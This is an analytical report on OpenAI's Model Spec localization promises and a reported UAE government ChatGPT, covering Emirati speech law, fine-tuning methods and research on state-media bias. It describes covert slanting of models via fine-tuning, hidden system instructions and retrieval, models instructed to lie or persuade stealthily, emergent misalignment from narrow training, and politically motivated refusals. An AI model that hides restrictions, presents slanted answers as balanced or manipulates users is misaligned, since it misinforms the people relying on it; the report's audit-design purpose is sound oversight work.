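
The December update added principles for users under 18, as described in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). CSDN, a Chinese website for programmers, has what appears to be a copy of the December text. This copy has the same red-line principles as the October version, including the exemption for legal compliance.

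The latest known version is from 18 August 2026, according to the notes. OpenAI lists changes about teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own capabilities, along with "a few other small changes", but mentions neither the red lines nor localization. The exemption is probably still in the text, but it is only a few words in brackets, which OpenAI could have removed or reworded as a small change. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also said it would no longer write a blog post about every update.

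The February statement summarises OpenAI's policy but isn't a version of the Spec. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so where the two differ, the Spec is the better guide to what OpenAI intends.

In March, OpenAI restated the promise in a third form, writing that it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in first-party deployments like ChatGPT. This covers only system messages, but Albergotti reported a different method, fine-tuning, for the UAE government. The Spec's localization promise is broader because it applies to any method, though again only in consumer products.

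### What kind of product the government version is

The Spec's list of definitions includes neither "first-party" nor "direct-to-consumer". This leaves some room for argument, because the government version could take several forms:

- The government could buy a ChatGPT subscription for its staff, with an administrator in charge of the accounts. The consumer red lines would then be optional.
- G42 or a ministry could build its own chatbot on OpenAI's models. It would be a developer, and the consumer red lines would again be optional, even if the chatbot served the public.
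- OpenAI could offer an Emirati ChatGPT directly to residents under an agreement with the government. The consumer red lines should then apply in full, even if the state paid for it.

OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the fine-tuned version was for the government's use, which suggests a staff subscription or a custom chatbot. In that case, the promise about substance and balance would not bind OpenAI.

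The same may be true of the Estonian pilot. It is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to educational institutions, so it looks like an organization's subscription. Estonia may well want the consumer rules anyway, but OpenAI's strongest promise about localization may not cover the pilot, which OpenAI gave as an example when it published the promise.

OpenAI has good reasons to give organizations more freedom. A shop's chatbot should be able to promote the shop's own products, and nobody could build a debating coach if every answer had to be balanced. But states get the same freedom, which is a problem.

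The Spec also "describes the model, not the entire product", as OpenAI explained in March. If G42 put a filter in front of the model to block questions about certain people, the model would never receive those questions, so its instructions would not affect the response. The universal red lines would still apply, because they are commitments about how OpenAI lets others use its models.

The table assumes that the government version is a staff subscription or a custom chatbot.

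| Rule | Level | Global version | Government version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or scaled manipulation | Universal red line | Binding | Binding |
| No political manipulation of particular people or groups | Root | Binding | Binding |
| Tell users about omissions that the law requires | System | Binding, also as a consumer red line | Applies unless OpenAI switches it off |
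| No localization that overrides rules above guideline level | Consumer red line | Binding, except for legal compliance | Optional |
| Objectivity | User | A default that localization may not override | A default that the government can override |
| No avoiding a topic because it is sensitive | Guideline | A default with no protection from localization | A default that the government can override |

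### Whether people can turn to the consumer product

OpenAI exempts organizations from the consumer red lines and adds, "Users can always access a transparent experience via our direct-to-consumer products." An employee who distrusts the chatbot at work can ask the ordinary ChatGPT the same question and compare the answers. The UAE plan fits this reasoning because it would keep the global version available there.

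But the consumer product isn't "always" available. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and any government can order internet providers to block it. The red-line principles don't make an organization's extra freedom depend on the consumer product being available. If the UAE blocked the global version after obtaining its own, the government version would keep its looser rules even though the justification for them no longer applied. OpenAI could fix this by applying the consumer red lines to any government version in a country where residents can't use the consumer product.

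There is no known plan to block the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE. A government could move most people to its own version without a block, by making that version free, the default, and linked to the services they already use for permits and bills. The global version would still be available, but few people would have a reason to use it.

Civil servants could have even less choice. Many employers forbid staff to paste internal documents into consumer services, for security reasons. If the government had such a rule, staff could still ask the global version general questions from their own phones, but could not use it to check the government version's summary of a confidential paper.

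OpenAI's second reason for giving developers so much freedom is that those who restrict their users too heavily will be "less competitive in an open market". This is plausible for recipe apps, but a ministry's staff use the chatbot that the ministry chooses, and residents who need to renew a licence can't switch to another provider.

The global consumer version may also omit material. If Emirati law forbids some material, a person who switches to that version won't find it there either, but they would at least get a notice that something was missing.

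### The same question in both versions

Suppose an Emirati civil servant and a private user in Dubai each ask for a summary of criticism of the UAE's foreign policy. A good summary would include the accusation, which the UAE denies, that it has armed the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war.

The private user has the global version, where no ministry can add instructions. Objectivity is the default, and the consumer red lines prevent localization from overriding it, so the model should report both the accusation and the denial. The user could also ask for the critics' case alone, because the model should generally argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion on request. OpenAI could leave Sudan out only if Emirati law required it, and the answer would then have to include a notice.

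The civil servant's answer depends on how OpenAI and the government set up their version. If they only improved its Emirati Arabic, the answer should match the private user's.

Now suppose the government, as the developer, has instructed the model to describe foreign policy as the government does. The model should follow that instruction, just as it should argue against affirmative action in OpenAI's example. It might leave out Sudan or mention only the denial. The civil servant couldn't get a balanced answer by asking for a neutral summary, because a developer's instructions take priority over a user's.

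The civil servant might at least learn that there is a restriction. Under the root-level rule on hidden instructions, the model should acknowledge in broad terms that it can't give a full account. If the government has marked the instruction as confidential, the model doesn't have to volunteer that there is a restriction. If the civil servant asks directly whether such an instruction exists, the model should normally decline to answer. In a similar example with a secret instruction, OpenAI treats both "yes" and "no" as violations, because "yes" reveals the secret and "no" is a lie.

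The civil servant should get a notice if a law required the model to leave out Sudan, but nobody would have to tell the civil servant if the government merely preferred to leave it out. The legal notice therefore doesn't cover the kind of political line that Albergotti's source described, unless the government writes that line into law.

Fine-tuning is harder to fit into the Spec, because the levels of authority apply to instructions, and a slant from training isn't an instruction. On one reading, such a slant would violate the Spec, because only an explicit instruction can override objectivity and the model would have received none. OpenAI also says the Spec's rules apply everywhere it deploys its models.

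On the other reading, OpenAI is allowed to do it. OpenAI bars localization from overriding objectivity only in consumer products, and it would hardly have needed that restriction if the ban applied everywhere. OpenAI has not said which reading is right. This question matters more than the one about hidden instructions, because a model trained to slant its answers has no instruction to disclose and may present those answers as balanced.

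### Whether a required political line is scaled manipulation

If the consumer red lines don't apply to the government version, the main remaining obstacle to giving it a political line is the universal ban on manipulation. Albergotti's source described only what the UAE hopes for, so the question is whether OpenAI would break its own rule by agreeing to it.

The red-line principles don't define manipulation, but other parts of the Spec suggest a definition. Under "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI lists ways a model could improperly steer people, including concealing relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. A political line on Sudan would probably involve all three. OpenAI also calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy", and the universal red lines forbid using the models to undermine human autonomy.

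Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI warns against avoiding topics in ways that, "if repeated at scale, may shut out some viewpoints from public life". If a state puts the same chatbot in every ministry, the chatbot repeats the same omission in thousands of conversations.

There is a reasonable case on the other side. The rule against steering concerns the model's own agenda, and here the agenda would be the government's. In its affirmative-action example, OpenAI also accepts that a developer may impose a political opinion without the user's knowledge. If every undisclosed viewpoint were manipulation, that example would cross OpenAI's own red line.

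The root-level rule on political manipulation also gives the government some room. It forbids content designed to manipulate particular individuals or demographic groups but allows political content for a broad audience, and presenting the same political line to everyone seems to qualify as the latter. The distinction isn't clear, though, because OpenAI's examples of forbidden requests include one about turning Indian voters against their government. By that standard, the residents of the UAE as a whole can also be a targeted group.

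Governments also have ordinary reasons to want a chatbot to present their positions. Foreign ministries expect their staff to write in line with official policy. A press officer who asks for talking points on Sudan wants the government's view and knows whose view it is, so a model that supplied it would not be manipulating the officer.

That defence works for drafting but not for briefing. An analyst who asks what critics are saying and gets a summary without their main accusation is misled, and may then mislead a minister. The government therefore has a practical reason not to want slanted briefings, because they would misinform its own staff.

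OpenAI's rules probably permit even a concealed line in a version for civil servants, because the affirmative-action example is specific and close to this case, whereas the ban on manipulation is general. That changes if the government offers the chatbot to the public. A concealed slant in factual answers to a country's residents is hard to describe as anything but manipulation at scale, and the freedom that OpenAI gives to one app among many is a poor precedent for a state. OpenAI notes that its Usage Policies also forbid political campaigning and generating political messaging at scale, so a ministry could not use its version to mass-produce posts defending its Sudan policy, even if every post were labelled with its source.

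OpenAI would decide all of this itself, because the red-line principles don't provide for outside review. It could remove much of the doubt by adding an example to the Spec in which the developer is a government.

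## What fine-tuning can change

OpenAI's promise about localization depends on developers being able to change the language and tone of a model's answers without changing their substance. Recent experiments support only the weaker claim that a developer can probably keep the substance close to the original by picking neutral examples and checking the results. These precautions are needed because a model learns the opinions in its examples along with the dialect. A developer who wants to change the substance has several inexpensive ways to do it.

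### Ways to adapt a finished model

Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with sample answers. A native speaker might write a question in Emirati Arabic about renewing a trade licence, followed by a good reply. The model learns to predict the reply piece by piece, as in pre-training, but from perhaps a few thousand chosen examples instead of trillions of words. If the sample answers about public services all praise the government, the model learns to praise it too.

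Preference training uses two answers to the same request and a judgement about which is better. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model from changing too much. This suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to write, such as a natural tone. The result depends heavily on the judges. If they keep preferring answers that leave out criticism, the model will learn to leave it out, even if nobody wrote such a rule. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper on a family of open models built around Arabic, describes combining sample answers with preferences as the usual way to teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions.

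An adapter is a small set of new parameters that a developer adds to a model and trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are large tables of numbers. One matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. In low-rank adaptation, a common technique, the developer trains two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a matrix of the original size, which the computer adds to the original. Together, the thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as the original. An adapter is only a place to store what the model learns, so a developer can train one with either sample answers or preferences.

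System messages, filters and retrieval don't change any of the model's parameters. In retrieval, a search program finds documents related to the user's question, for example in a ministry's library of regulations, and gives them to the model with the question.

| Method | What it changes | Main cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | Parameters, and so potentially any answer | Native speakers' time, some computing | Return to a saved copy; removing one lesson is hard |
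| Preference training | Parameters, and so potentially any answer | Many comparisons by people or models, more computing | Return to a saved copy; removing one lesson is hard |
| Adapter | A small added set of parameters, but potentially any answer | The same examples, less computing and storage | Switch it off |
| System message | The instructions the model receives | Very little | Delete or rewrite it |
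| Retrieval | The documents the model receives | Building and updating a library | Remove or replace documents |
| Filter | Which questions and answers get through | Building it, and wrongly blocking harmless material | Switch it off |

Users can sometimes get round restrictions of all these kinds, so in practice a restriction makes an answer harder to get rather than impossible.

The "new layers" that Albergotti mentioned could be adapters. They could also be layers in the engineering sense, the successive steps in which a language model processes text, since a developer can add more of them. Or the phrase could loosely describe post-training as a layer on top of pre-training.

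The method affects how far a restriction spreads more than it affects the answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a restriction in the software around a model affects only the service of the company that added it, while one in the parameters goes with every copy of the model. OpenAI doesn't release the parameters of its main ChatGPT models, so an Emirati restriction would reach other countries only if OpenAI used the same adapted model there.

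### How well models handle Emirati Arabic

The case for a regional version starts with the local dialect, where models have real room to improve. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 3,135 multiple-choice exam questions that hired translators put into five Arabic dialects, including Emirati. The questions cover 32 subjects, from anatomy to international law. The researchers gave them to 19 open-weight models in each dialect, in standard Arabic and in the original English. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right.

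| Version of the questions | Average correct answers, 19 models |
|---|---|
| English | 62.8% |
| Standard Arabic | 51.9% |
| Emirati | 49.8% |
| Egyptian | 48.9% |
| Saudi | 48.2% |
| Syrian | 46.6% |
| Moroccan | 45.0% |

Most of the loss came from switching from English to Arabic. Using Emirati lowered scores by only another two points, and the models did better in it than in any other dialect. This may be partly because the Emirati translations share much of their vocabulary with standard Arabic, as exam questions about law or anatomy tend to. Everyday speech would probably be harder for the models.

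The models were much worse at recognising the dialect. When Altakrori and colleagues asked them to choose among the five dialects and standard Arabic, the models correctly identified only 5.8% of Emirati questions, well below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. A model that mistakes Emirati for standard Arabic may interpret the question correctly but still reply in the wrong register.

Telling the models which dialect they were reading lowered their accuracy on the Emirati questions by 2.3 points on average. This suggests that a line in a system message is a poor substitute for examples, although the experiment tested how well the models chose exam answers, not how well they wrote.

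Good training examples are also hard to find. In a first quality check, native speakers found Saudi words in some of the Emirati translations, and the translators had to revise them. A developer who buys "Gulf Arabic" text in bulk could easily train a model on the wrong country's dialect.

All 19 models were small for their time, with 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the results are little guide to how well ChatGPT does. Size helps, as a later Jais model with about 72 billion parameters, made by G42's Inception, got 68.8% of the Emirati questions right and 76.2% of the English ones, a gap of 7 points instead of 13.

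Larger models still make many mistakes on local matters. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 and Kimi K3 on 31 prompts in Saudi dialect. Experts wrote the prompts to require knowledge that comes from living in the country and is hard to find online. The paper analyses 466 separate errors, including cases where a model mixed languages. The prompts were designed to be difficult, so this count doesn't reflect ordinary use, but it shows that leading models still had room for improvement in a neighbouring dialect this summer.

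These tests also complicate OpenAI's distinction between language and substance. The models answered more exam questions wrong in Emirati than in English, although the content was the same. The language of a question therefore changes the facts a user gets, even without any political intention. Fine-tuning on Emirati could reduce this difference, so a regional version might answer questions in Emirati more accurately than the global one.

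### When the politics comes with the language

Text in a language conveys its writers' views as well as the language's grammar. Much of it comes from people and institutions with something to promote, including governments, which publish a great deal.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined state media in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models. It found that state media supplied 5.3% of the Arabic pages, 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese pages. About 83% of the Arabic state media pages came from outlets whose editorial line a government controls. The UAE ranked 12th of 136 countries for state media in English, with about two million pages, counting copies collected at different times. Nearly all of these pages came from editorially controlled outlets.

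OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so these shares only suggest what its models may have been trained on. A model trained on all of these sources learns several competing accounts rather than a single Arab viewpoint, because Qatar is another of the largest sources, and Qatari and Emirati outlets spent years attacking each other's governments.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how state-controlled news affects a model. They started with the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training separately on three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, and a random sample of Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds of news. They then gave each resulting model ordinary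 post-training in English and asked it about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The original model had called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles, the model denied this and called the country a democracy. English post-training did not remove the slant, so a company can't assume that its usual assistant training will correct biases the model learned earlier.

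The random web pages matter even more for OpenAI's promise because nobody had chosen them for their politics. They also made the answers more favourable, though less so than the scripted news, and the model trained on them still called China an autocracy. In this experiment, just giving a model more text in a country's language changed the substance of its answers about that country's government.

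The parallel with the UAE is imperfect. Waight and colleagues continued pre-training on whole documents, whereas OpenAI was reportedly fine-tuning, which normally uses a smaller set of examples that someone can read and select. Llama 2 is also old and small, though the researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1. Emirati state media mostly write in standard Arabic, so a collection of dialect conversations might contain few official phrases. The risk would be greater if a government department supplied the examples from its own press releases and call-centre scripts.

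Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same question about Chinese politics, asked once in Chinese and once in English. The answers were translated so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

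Across 37 countries, the models also tended to give more favourable answers about a government when prompted in the local language if the country had little press freedom. Waight and colleagues included only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. This excluded Arabic, so their comparison can't show whether ChatGPT favours the Emirati government in Arabic. But their findings make the global version an uncertain baseline, since its answers may differ between Arabic and English even before OpenAI adapts it.

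### Side effects of narrow training

A developer could try to avoid this by keeping political material out of the examples. That should help, but fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects far from those in the examples.

Kai Chen and others found in a 2024 study, cited by Li and colleagues, that even small amounts of ideologically biased fine-tuning data could shift a model's positions, including on topics the data didn't cover. Twenty slanted answers about foreign policy hidden among thousands about permits might therefore affect a model's answers on labour law. Whether twenty would be enough depends on the model and the rest of the data.

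In the best-known case of such a side effect, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. When they fine-tuned it on the same code, but with requests that made clear the user wanted flawed code for a class on security, the effect went away.

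This last detail is useful for anyone adapting a model for a ministry. A training example in which an official asks for and receives talking points in defence of government policy should teach the model to write talking points when asked. If the developer uses the same text as the reply to a neutral question, it teaches the model to present the government's case as fact. Nobody seems to have tested this with a government's political line, so it's only a reasonable guess.

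Dialect training can have side effects, which make a political slant hard to rule out, but a developer can test for them. OpenAI could ask the model several hundred political questions before and after the training and compare the answers. If they differed in substance, it could add examples of balanced answers and train the model again. This wouldn't prove that every answer had kept its substance, but OpenAI could measure how well it was keeping its promise, and outsiders could ask to see the results.

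### Changing the substance on purpose

None of this does much to stop a customer who wants slanted answers, and they may not even need fine-tuning.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory, and to lie if necessary. The model could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported greater trust in AI.

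A few lines of instruction therefore completely changed the substance of the answers. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them in the first place, so a company's own training can keep a model from following a customer's instructions.

That is encouraging as far as false claims go, but promoting a political line rarely requires them. A summary of Emirati foreign policy that lists aid deliveries and peace talks but omits the accusations about Sudan could be accurate in every sentence. Neither an instruction to be truthful nor training to refuse conspiracy theories would necessarily prevent a model from writing it.

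Retrieval can have a similar effect without any instruction about politics. Li and colleagues asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries involved. In some runs they first gave the models Wikipedia articles, and in others articles from state media. When a model was given only one claimant's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments mostly publish for foreigners.

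The UAE has a dispute of this kind with Iran, which controls three Gulf islands that the UAE claims. An assistant for Emirati officials that searched only Emirati sources would probably describe the islands as occupied Emirati territory, even if its builders had meant only to keep it up to date with official documents.

The researchers also reported that state media made the models less factual, but it lowered factuality scores in only eight of 16 settings, left them about the same in six and raised them in two. The scores measured agreement with Wikipedia, so fine-tuning on Wikipedia naturally improved them. All four models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognizing partisan sources.

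A practical advantage of retrieval for a government is that answers can cite their sources. An official can then see when every source is a state news agency and take that into account, which users can't do when the slant is in the model's parameters.

### Refusals and evasive answers

A government can also prevent a model from answering. Chinese models are the most useful comparison, because China requires its AI companies to restrict political content and researchers have studied the results closely.

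Liu and colleagues compared ten models: four from American companies, four from Chinese companies and two small open-weight ones. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country. The three versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government, so any difference in refusals had to come from the place.

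| Models | Refusals, set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in a Chinese city.

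The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests for help in organising people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused organising requests more often even when the people being organised wanted to support the government. Researchers have long observed that Chinese censors care more about collective action than about criticism, and the models' refusals followed a similar pattern. But the models were less selective than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking for help in organising anyone.

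Liu and colleagues also asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four Chinese models did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled criticism as something other than mobilisation about 95% of the time, so they could tell the two apart. The companies may have made the restrictions broad because letting something forbidden through could harm them more than blocking something harmless. If Emirati law were vague and the penalties high, OpenAI would have the same incentive.

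The American models' refusals are harder to explain, because none of their makers has to enforce Chinese speech law on users abroad. These refusals are consistent with the Oversight Board's finding that models refuse more often when asked to criticise restrictive governments. Liu and colleagues can't say what causes the difference in either group, because they observed the models' behaviour but not their training. They also couldn't show that Chinese models as a group refuse political requests disproportionately compared with other sensitive requests. They found a gap, but with eight models it could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when they left out the two most permissive American models.

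Evasive answers are easier to miss than refusals. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' political answers were evasive, compared with 2% in English. In these answers, the models hedged heavily or sent the user to official channels without refusing. A test in English that counted only refusals would have missed most of this evasion.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into error messages, fixed texts and replies the model generates. The form can give a clue to the method behind a refusal. Error messages and fixed texts suggest a filter outside the model. Gemini's public website, for example, refused questions about political figures more often than the other systems in the study because of its safety filters. A refusal the model generates is more ambiguous, and sometimes occurs only because the model lacks information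 about the person.

### How far a hidden slant moves opinion

Suppose a government did get a slanted chatbot. Its effect on what people believe might be smaller than critics fear.

The closest experiment is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third did too, then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

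Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation at the end moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Its effect had less time to fade, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

Most earlier studies measured only open persuasion, and they found large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that frontier models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power AI shows in such studies has not shown up in the real world. Study participants have agreed to discuss a political question, but people outside studies mostly ask a chatbot for help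 with something else, so a slant on economic policy has few chances to appear.

This is good evidence against the idea that a slightly biased chatbot will quietly convert a population. It's weaker evidence about a government tool, which differs from the experiment in several ways:

- The hidden chatbot argued against a view that people already held. Many officials will have no opinion on, say, a border dispute in the Horn of Africa, and it is easier to give someone a first impression than to change their mind.
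- Government policy comes up all the time in a ministry. An assistant that officials use for briefings would have many more chances to apply its slant than a general chatbot with an agenda on one economic issue.
- The experiment lasted eight weeks, but an official might use the same assistant for years. Small effects could add up over that time or fade as quickly as they appear, and nobody knows which.
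- People in the experiment could hear other opinions elsewhere. A chatbot that repeats what the newspapers and television already report has less to change, but it also removes one place where people might have found something different.
- Velez and colleagues measured attitudes, but leaving out a fact can do harm without changing anyone's attitude.

The last difference seems the most important. The UAE's officials presumably already know their government's position on Sudan, and few would need persuading, so the risk is that the chatbot gives them worse information. The public would face a similar problem if ministries offered it to them. A resident who asks about workers' rights needs to know the rules and the common abuses, whatever they think of the government.

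*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when participants first saw a card disclosing its intention to persuade and its exact instructions. The study used 60 positions on British policy, chosen because AI had been good at persuading people about them in earlier research. A government that wanted to persuade people would therefore have a reason not to show them the system message.

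### How an outsider could test a regional version

If OpenAI released a regional version of ChatGPT, researchers could check without seeing the training data whether the substance of its answers had changed. They would need to ask both the regional and standard versions matched questions in at least two languages, because comparing versions and comparing languages test different things.

| What the tester changes | What a difference in the answers suggests |
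|---|---|
| Government version or global version | An effect of the adaptation |
| Arabic or English | An effect of the language, possibly from pre-training |
| The UAE or a similar country | Special treatment of the UAE |
| A political or a non-political form of the request | A political restriction, and not general caution |

The most important comparison is between the government and global versions in the same language. If a tester compared the government version in Arabic with the global version in English, any slant could come from Arabic text in the original training data, as Waight and colleagues' results suggest, and OpenAI could fairly deny having added it. The test should include Emirati dialect as a third language, because training on dialect examples might have changed the model's answers most in that dialect.

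For the other country, the tester can copy the method of Liu and colleagues and change only the names, pairing a request to summarize criticism of the UAE's foreign policy with the same request about Qatar's. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) offers a way to separate political censorship from ordinary safety measures by removing the political content from a request and checking whether refusals fall. If a model declines to help plan a march but will help plan a parade with the same route and number of people, the refusal is probably political.

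The test also needs non-political questions, such as how to renew a passport or convert a recipe, to check whether the versions differ in general quality. A government version based on an older model would make more mistakes on every subject, and a tester who asked only political questions could take them for political bias.

Before collecting any answers, the testers should write a checklist of facts for each question. For the summary of foreign policy criticism, it could include the accusation that the UAE armed one side in Sudan, who has made it, what evidence they give, and the UAE's denial. People who don't know which version produced an answer then score it for:

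- refusal, including whether it was an error message, a fixed text or in the model's own words;
- evasion, where the answer discusses something related and doesn't give what the user asked for;
- omission, as the share of the checklist that is missing;
- factual errors, which the scorers check against sources they agreed on beforehand;
- tone, in a separate score, because OpenAI allows localization to change it.

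Keeping accuracy apart from approval is essential, and the Emirati ranking of chatbots did not do this.

Translating all the answers into one language helps hide which version they came from. AI can do much of the scoring if people check a sample. Liu and colleagues used two AI reviewers, whose scores agreed very closely with human scores on 480 answers. Omissions would probably need more human work than refusals, since a scorer has to notice what is missing.

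Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, one striking example proves little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in omissions from 10% to 20% of answers, testers need about 200 independent answers from each version. Asking 20 questions ten times each would not be enough, since answers to the same question resemble each other. Testers should also use new accounts with memory switched off and, because OpenAI updates its models often, question both versions on the same day.

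Access is the main practical problem. Anyone can use the global version, so researchers in Dubai and London could ask it the same questions at the same time and look for changes that OpenAI had made for Emirati law. They can't use a version on a ministry's internal network, and an official who tested it for them might be taking a serious personal risk. OpenAI or the UAE would have to give auditors access. The auditors' tests could show that the government version leaves out more than the global one, but they would also need the system message, document library and training examples to find out why.

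## What Emirati law restricts and what a notice tells the user

OpenAI told Albergotti that it would change the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. That law is broad, and several of its provisions could cover ordinary answers about Emirati politics, religion or homosexuality. In its February statement on localization, OpenAI didn't say which provisions it means to apply.

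### The law on rumours and cybercrimes

The UAE's main criminal law on online speech is *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* (2021). It took effect on 2 January 2022, and Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021 on Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes* lists it as in force. Much of it concerns hacking and fraud, but Articles 20 to 28 mostly cover speech about the state, and later articles cover morals, religion and false news.

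Article 25 comes closest to restricting ordinary political criticism. It applies to anyone who publishes material meant to mock or harm the standing of the UAE, its institutions, its founding leaders or its public figures. The penalty in the 2021 text is up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $136,000).

Article 20 carries life imprisonment for calls to overthrow or change the government and for protest against the "basic principles" of the system. A court might read that phrase to cover someone who argues online for an elected parliament with real powers.

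For a chatbot, Article 52 may matter most, because it doesn't require an intention to insult anyone. It covers false and misleading reports, as well as reports "contrary to what has been announced officially". Offenders face at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams. Both minimums double if the report turns public opinion against the authorities or appears during a crisis.

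Under that wording, a report that contradicts a government denial could be an offence even if it is true. The UAE has denied arming the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan, so OpenAI's exemption for legal compliance might allow ChatGPT to leave out that accusation.

Article 37 prohibits offending Islamic sanctities, insulting any recognised monotheistic religion, and "condoning, inciting to or promoting sins". The penalty rises to as much as seven years in prison for insulting God or the prophets, opposing Islam or preaching another religion.

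The law does not mention homosexuality. Article 33 covers inciting people to "immoral acts", Article 34 covers obscene material and anything else that would violate public morals, and a prosecutor could treat a defence of gay rights as promoting a sin under Article 37. None of these articles makes clear whether explaining the arguments for gay marriage is a crime. The general criminal code also applies where its penalties are heavier. The government amended that code in December 2025, according to Aletihad's *UAE Government issues Federal Decree-Law amending certain provisions* (2025).

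A joint statement by ARTICLE 19 and other organisations, *United Arab Emirates*, called the 2021 law a severe threat to freedom of expression. That law replaced a 2012 cybercrime law, which the authorities had used to sentence the Emirati human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison.

### The media law and its fines

The media are governed by a separate law, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* (2023). It replaced a press law from 1980, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Practical insights into UAE Federal Decree Law No 55 2023*. The new law took effect on 1 December 2023, and more detailed regulations followed on 31 October 2024, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Media Law and Advertising Standards in the UAE* (2025).

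Under the standards in Article 17, everyone who works in the media must respect religion and the system of government, and avoid harming foreign relations or offending society's prevailing values. They must also respect "the State's orientation and policy at the internal and international levels". A commentator who called the UAE's Sudan policy a disaster might breach that standard even if all their facts were correct.

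OpenAI promises a notice when the law requires an omission, but not when a government customer prefers one. That distinction is unclear if the law already requires respect for government policy, because a political line can then be both a preference and a legal requirement. Article 12 exempts government agencies' digital platforms from one of the law's licensing requirements but applies the content standards to all digital media. A ministry that offered a chatbot to the public could therefore argue that the law required it to keep the answers respectful of government policy.

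The UAE government's *Cabinet Resolution No. (42) of 2025* (2025) sets fines for breaching each standard, at four levels of severity. A committee of three to seven media specialists considers the material's political, social and economic impact. The fines took effect on 29 May 2025, according to Rasheed's *Up to Dh1 million penalties for violating UAE new media law*. Repeating a violation within a year doubles the fine, which is why some reports give a maximum of 1 million dirhams and others, such as Gulf Today's *UAE reveals 20 binding standards for media content* (2025), give 2 million.

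The table sets the criminal penalties in the 2021 law beside the highest fine for a first breach of the nearest media standard.

| Subject | Criminal penalty, 2021 law | Highest first media fine (dirhams) |
|---|---|---|
| Calling for a change of government or opposing the system's basic principles | Life imprisonment | 500,000 |
| Mocking or damaging the reputation of the state or its public figures | Up to 5 years and up to 500,000 dirhams | 500,000 |
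| Offending a foreign country | At least 6 months, 100,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both | 250,000 |
| False news | At least 1 year and at least 100,000 dirhams | 100,000 |
| Offending religion or promoting sins | Prison, 250,000 to 1 million dirhams, or both; up to 7 years for some offences | 1,000,000 |
| Material against public morals | Prison, 250,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both | 100,000 |

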